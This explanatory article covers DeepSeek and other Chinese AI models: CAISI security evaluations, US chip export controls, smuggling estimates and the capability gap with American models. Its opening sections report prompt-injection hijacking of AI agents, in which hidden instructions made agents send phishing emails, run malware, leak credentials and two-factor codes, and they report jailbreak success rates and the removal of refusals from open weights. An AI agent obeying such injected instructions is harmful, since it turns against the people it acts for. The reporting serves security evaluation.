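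An AI agent can act on someone's behalf, for example by reading email and sending replies. An attacker can hijack the agent to act against that person by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Ticong reported that the original R1 tried to send out two-factor security codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

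Running the weights locally does not fix this, and CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself. A local agent with access to a company's inbox could still send private data to an attacker, even though none of it goes to DeepSeek. Anyone who hosts the weights can also remove the model's refusals, so its resistance to jailbreaks is weak protection against a determined user.

Later results are mixed. *Security Stress Test*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that attacks on DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards succeeded in 98% to 100% of tests in every domain. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it and that it refused most malicious requests about hacking, even with a jailbreak. It was less resistant than the closed American models to attacks tailored to it, and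 it never refused tasks that involved building working exploits. Still, its results suggest that a Chinese developer can publish an open-weight model with a far lower hijacking rate than R1's.

### Can CAISI's results be trusted?

CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models. When it published the DeepSeek results, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said they showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". This political interest is a good reason to check CAISI's work, and outsiders can check part of it because DeepSeek's weights are public, CAISI named the models it compared, and some of the tests it used are public. CAISI also uses private tests, including the hijacking test in its GLM-5.2 assessment. Keeping the questions secret stops developers from training on them, but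 also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests exactly.

CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese developers. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven tests, and its findings on GLM-5.2's security were partly positive. An agency set on making Chinese AI look bad would probably have withheld both. Pan and Xu independently reached a similar conclusion about censorship and made their data public.

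A more serious problem is the choice of what to compare. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can add safeguards around a model, including separate programs that screen requests and answers. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested American models with these safeguards on and Chinese models without them. It warned that tests through the Chinese companies' own services might give different results. The comparison fairly tests what a business gets when it hosts the Chinese weights itself, but it exaggerates how much of the gap comes from the models' training.

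If CAISI's 2025 tests had the same imbalance, the fairest comparison for R1 would be gpt-oss, which also has open weights. But CAISI's published summary gives only a combined figure for the American models. FAR.AI ran all its attacks on V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own service, and they nearly always worked, which suggests that using the service would not have closed the gap in CAISI's tests.

American models can be hijacked too. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, although success rates differed sharply. Even a low rate is dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 4% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has about a one in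 three chance of succeeding at least once. At R1's 37%, the chance is 99%. Choosing an American model lowers the risk considerably, but a company would still be unwise to let the agent send money or passwords without a person's approval.

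## What DeepSeek showed about US export controls

DeepSeek released R1 more than two years after the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Guardian's description of its episode does not mention these export controls, but the launch raised the question of whether they had failed. The answer depends on which chips DeepSeek used, when it bought them and how well Chinese AI has done since.

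### DeepSeek's chips and the rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, issued its first broad rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a licence for export to China if it reached both a score of 4,800 for calculating power and a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. To get the score, the bureau multiplied the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it handled. The speed matters because large models train on thousands of linked chips.

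The rules restricted only chips that reached both the calculating-power and link-speed thresholds, so Nvidia could slow the H100's links, keep its calculating power and sell it in China as the H800. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the link-speed threshold, so the H800 needed a licence too. Nvidia then made the H20 for China, a chip that calculates slowly but has fast memory.

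| Chip | Calculating power | Link speed (GB/s) | Sales to China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | about 5,000 | 600 | restricted from October 2022 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | about 2,400 | 900 | legal until April 2025, allowed again from July 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | possible with a licence under a January 2026 rule |

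DeepSeek stockpiled A100s long before the ban. BBC News reported in January 2025 that estimates range from 10,000 to 50,000, and DeepSeek has acknowledged the lower figure. Even 10,000 A100s can do about as many 8-bit operations as 3,150 H100s, which is more than the 2,048 H800s used to train V3 can do. DeepSeek used A100s for its early experiments in developing R1.

DeepSeek could have bought the H800s legally between the two rules, for much of 2023, though the DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report doesn't give the purchase date. DeepSeek trained V3 on them in 2024, after Nvidia could no longer sell them in China without a licence. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis guessed that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. These include the H800 and H20 as well as the H100, so his guess doesn't show how many chips, if any, DeepSeek obtained illegally.

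A sales ban has no effect on chips that a company already owns. If two countries have equal stocks on the day of a ban, and one can buy no more while the other doubles its stock every year, the second will have twice as many chips after one year and eight times as many after three. When R1 appeared, the H800 had been off the market for only about 15 months, so R1 was an early and rather weak test of the controls.

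### Did the controls fail?

One view is that scarcity made DeepSeek more efficient and so defeated the purpose of the rules. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney told BBC News that the restrictions had "forced Chinese companies like DeepSeek to innovate". Some of DeepSeek's engineering fits this view well. The company put a lot of work into keeping its chips busy while data crossed the H800's slow links, a problem that existed only because of the 2022 threshold.

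The other view is that R1 ran on chips bought before the rules took full effect, and that a shortage of compute was still holding DeepSeek back. The best evidence for this comes from Liang, who named chips rather than money as the obstacle. In a July 2024 interview that the newsletter ChinaTalk translated, he also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed twice as much computing power as the best foreign ones because their model design and training were weaker, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. Together, these meant they needed four times the computing power for the same result. He said DeepSeek was trying to close this gap, which suggests it had not found an advantage in having fewer chips.

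A shortage of chips does not explain all of DeepSeek's efficiency gains, because a laboratory with plenty of chips could have had at least one of the same ideas. Liang said the design that reduces the model's memory use came from a young researcher who had studied how such designs were evolving and thought of an alternative. A team then spent months making it work.

Even if scarcity did encourage better methods, other companies can use them too. A developer's capability depends roughly on its number of chips multiplied by how efficiently it uses them. DeepSeek published its methods, so an American company with ten times the chips could adopt them and still be ahead by a factor of ten. But the value of the extra chips is uncertain, because if a follower can match last year's best model cheaply, ten times the hardware may give a lead of only a few months.

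People also disagree about what the controls were supposed to do. They failed if the aim was to stop China from building a model as good as R1, but if it was to keep Chinese developers behind, the size of the gap matters more than any one launch. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, thought the timing of R1's release was deliberate. He said the Chinese government wanted everyone to conclude that "export controls don't work".

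DeepSeek's purchase records would help settle the argument, as would a comparison of how quickly developers with many chips and developers with few find ways to save computing. Neither is public, but researchers can still look at how badly Chinese companies want more chips, whether they fall further behind as their old chips age, and what happens when their supply suddenly shrinks.

### The rules after R1

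Five days before R1's release, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

US policy on chip sales to China changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell the H20 chip there. China had already imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The US lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip. China's own restrictions therefore caused some of the later shortage, which makes the effect of the US rules harder to measure.

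In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking a 25% share. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory, so Washington was prepared to license a better chip than the ones it had restricted in 2022. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the terms. Among other things, buyers had to show adequate security procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

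By 11 May 2026 the bureau had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had requested. The figures come from a House committee and appeared in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The bureau approved 150,000 of the chips for Tencent, more than 70 times the number used to train V3. But Nvidia described its actual shipments as limited, and in November it said it had stopped them.

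In 2025 a committee of several agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. American suppliers need a licence, which is hard to get, to sell to companies on that list. By June 2026 the administration still had not listed them because it was wary of raising tensions with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters.

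The biggest remaining gap was that a Chinese company could generally use restricted chips over the internet if they sat in someone else's data centre outside China. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department released a rule meant to close that gap. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. They also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for American companies and the exporter meets reporting requirements. Computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt.

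News agencies gave different dates for when this rule began. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) that it took effect immediately, on 16 November, while Reuters gave 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) supports Reuters' date, because it makes the rule effective on publication in the Federal Register, which was scheduled for 19 November. Data centres that already served Chinese companies on a large scale have 90 days from then, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue.

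Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold for "large" as 12 million on the bureau's scale of calculating power, added up across a data centre or a group of linked ones. At about 15,800 per chip, that is roughly 760 H100s. V3's cluster would have been well over the limit. But in about five months, 760 such chips could supply the 2.8 million GPU-hours that V3 needed, so a company could still repeat that training run without passing the threshold. Newer models that need far more computing would be much harder to train this way.

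### How many chips reached China anyway

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. Its 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Researchers calculated this figure as a weighted combination of two estimates. For the first, they added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing on the way to legitimate buyers, discounted the total for claims that might be wrong, and scaled it up for undetected cases, which gave a central estimate of about 530,000. For the second, they multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each seemed to handle, which gave about 700,000.

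The agreement is encouraging, but both methods involve a lot of guesswork. Two alleged schemes account for nearly 90% of the missing chips in the first calculation. One involves employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom US prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware, although the indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth reached China. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company under investigation. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's records of the company's sites accounted for only about 86,000. The detection rate is even less certain. Epoch AI considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible, and the lower rate implies eight times as much smuggling as the higher one.

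Trade records are also consistent with large-scale smuggling, though they don't show who received the chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which is good evidence that compute is still scarce in China. Buyers would not pay that much, and take the trouble, if software could easily replace the hardware. But the volume of smuggled chips shows that the controls leaked badly, so we can't infer from China's progress since 2022 what a country would achieve if its supply were actually cut off.

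In July 2026 someone leaked minutes of a meeting between Liang and investors. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang said that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, and that bigger Chinese internet companies needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". If the minutes are accurate, Liang seems to have admitted that DeepSeek could get hardware that US rules prohibit. This doesn't establish that DeepSeek used such hardware for R1, eighteen months earlier.

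Chinese manufacturers can't yet replace what the controls keep out. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The software for Chinese chips is also unstable and poorly documented, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years.

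### How far behind is DeepSeek?

In May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but about eight months behind the leading American ones. It was roughly as good as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

To get a single score for each model, CAISI treated models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability and each task a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them:

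chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by fitting them to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests. It put the abilities on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 or 13 times better. On a task where V4 Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

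DeepSeek's published results made V4 Pro look only about two months behind. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests.

| Test | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench (translating software, not public) | 44% | 78% |
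| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 71% |

A test can't reveal much of a gap when both models get nearly everything right, as they do in mathematics. The two private tests are more informative because developers can't train on the questions. CAISI also committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, so it didn't pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. Still, it weighted five subject areas equally, so hacking counted as much as mathematics. Someone who wanted a model mainly for mathematics would find V4 Pro much closer to the leading models.

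Chow (2026) gave a newer and more dramatic estimate in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, published in the South China Morning Post that July. Chow wrote that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks" after Moonshot and Alibaba released new models. Alibaba owns the newspaper, as the article acknowledges. The claim doesn't necessarily contradict CAISI's, since it concerns later models. But Chow made it within days of their release, and V4 Pro's case is a reason for caution about first impressions. CAISI's figure has a published method and is the better guide, at least to the size of the lead in the spring.

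Chow noted that in late 2022 some experts had put the American lead at three years or more. Even on CAISI's less flattering estimate, the gap has shrunk a great deal under the controls. That counts against any claim that the controls would steadily push China further behind. They may still have had an effect, because Chinese developers might have caught up faster with unlimited chips. Those developers also had help from smuggled and rented hardware, and from distilling American models.

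### Delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

By late 2026, American companies and the US government were trying to stop Chinese developers from renting chips and distilling American models. A Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), described the early effects. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but missed the date, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation. The new rule on renting chips could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing abroad.

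All of this came from unnamed people familiar with the companies' plans. Two of them described Z.AI's missed date, but only one blamed the safeguards against distillation, and Z.AI did not respond to the agency's request for comment. A company that is late with a product may also find it convenient to blame foreign restrictions. The chip rule had been in force for only a week, so the sources were predicting its effects.

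But if the forecasts are right, they strengthen the case that compute was the constraint all along, because a company that could make up for a shortage with better engineering would not expect to take twice as long over each model. In the same week, however, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that it says performs as well as models three or four times the size. This is the kind of saving people meant when they said after R1 that scarcity leads to efficiency.

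Moonshot's release schedule after the February deadline will be a better test of the export controls than R1 was, provided the government enforces the rule and doesn't license most of the existing arrangements. If Moonshot keeps to its six-month schedule, defenders of the controls will find that hard to explain. A slowdown would be harder to interpret, because the chip rule and the safeguards against distillation take effect at nearly the same time.
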